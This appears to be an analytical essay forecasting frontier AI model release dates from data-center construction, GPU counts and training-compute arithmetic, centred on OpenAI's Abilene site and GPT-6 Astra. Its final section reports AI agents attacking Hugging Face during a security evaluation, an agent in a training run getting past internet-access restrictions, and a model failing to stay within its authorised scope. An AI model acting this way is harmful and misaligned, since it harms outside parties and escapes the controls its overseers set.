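A finished roof is an earlier sign of a coming model. Epoch AI's figure for the time from roof to operation is 150 days, and the median lag from operation to release is 155 days, so a model would appear about ten months after the roof is finished. Using the shortest and longest lags in the stated cases gives 9 to 13 months.

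Chip purchases can also limit the schedule. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes very roughly half a year and building a data center takes one to two years. The two can overlap if a company orders chips during construction. Epoch AI expects growth in training compute to slow as runs need larger investments with longer lead times, so extrapolating past growth could give dates that are too early.

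Abilene provides a test of the simple method. A forecaster who knew at the end of 2025 that two buildings were open, and had only the Grok lags of 142 and 168 days to go by, would have predicted a new model between 15 May and 10 June 2026. GPT-5.5 came out three weeks before that window, and GPT-6 Astra came out 85 days after it. As a forecast of when OpenAI would release a model from a record run, the window was almost three months too early, because the company used the site for another model first.

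Dean's forecast of April 2025 was more ambitious. He projected the training runs of a leading AI company, using OpenAI as the illustration, from the growth of the world's computing capacity:

| Model in the forecast | Training period | Operations (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ |

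The GPUs in a GB200 system do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At Dean's 30% utilization, and with Infobae's unconfirmed run length, 100,000 of them would do:

90 days: 100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 7,776,000 = 5.8 × 10²⁶ operations

120 days: 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations

Astra's run was therefore probably a seventh to a fifth the size of the run Dean expected to end in February 2026, and it finished several months later. Dean's figure covers all of a model's training, while OpenAI's description of Astra may cover only one run. Even if the rest of Astra's training used as much computing as that run, the total would be less than half of Dean's figure.

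Dean's forecast of the size of OpenAI's fleet was good, but his forecast of how much of it OpenAI would use to train one model was much too high. He assumed that there would be 18 million H100e worldwide during Agent-1's training and that the leading company would have 9% of them, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI later estimated that 16 million were operating at the end of 2025 and that OpenAI was using 1.74 million of them. But Dean assumed that 40% of the company's chips, or about 650,000 H100e, would train Agent-1 for eight months, and Astra's run used about 250,000. Satellite images can improve only the estimate of the fleet's size.

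The same method gives a range for the next large run at Abilene. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects OpenAI's next model to need 400,000 GPUs, according to Infobae. He has an interest in selling them, but the number fits the site, since eight buildings with 50,400 GPUs each hold 403,200. Infobae's estimate of the power needed also agrees with the site's facility power:

5,556 racks × 140 kW × 1.5 = 1.17 GW

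Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings were operating from 1 November 2026. Adding 120 to 253 days gives a release between 1 March and 12 July 2027. Huang gave no date. OpenAI may use part of the site for customers, so the training run may be smaller or take place elsewhere.

### When developers pause

All of these calculations assume that a developer trains and releases models as fast as it can. OpenAI twice chose to go slower in the summer of 2026. In July, its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the company then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, to tighten its network controls and monitoring.

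OpenAI's hold on larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra lasted longer. On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller training and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. The hold lasted 39 days if it began on 20 July, when the company discovered its agents' role in the attack.

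Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking capabilities. The company's safety rules required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI released the model 27 days after the report, at first to a limited set of organisations.

These decisions don't explain most of Astra's long lag. Subtracting the two-week pause and all 27 days after 7 August would still leave 212 days, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5. The main cause is more likely that GPT-5.5 used the same buildings first. The hold on the large run would delay Astra's successors.

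According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced in September that it was again pausing training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

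A pause is hard to see from outside because the chips can serve customers or run smaller experiments while the large run waits. Developers' announcements are the main evidence, and a company has less reason to announce a short delay that doesn't follow a public incident.

Shelved models also distort the average lag. A table of releases leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, although its lag is already longer than planned and still growing. If developers hold back more models, a median calculated only from released ones will be too short. A forecaster can correct for this by counting each unreleased model's lag as at least the time elapsed so far, but must know that the model exists and where the company trained it.
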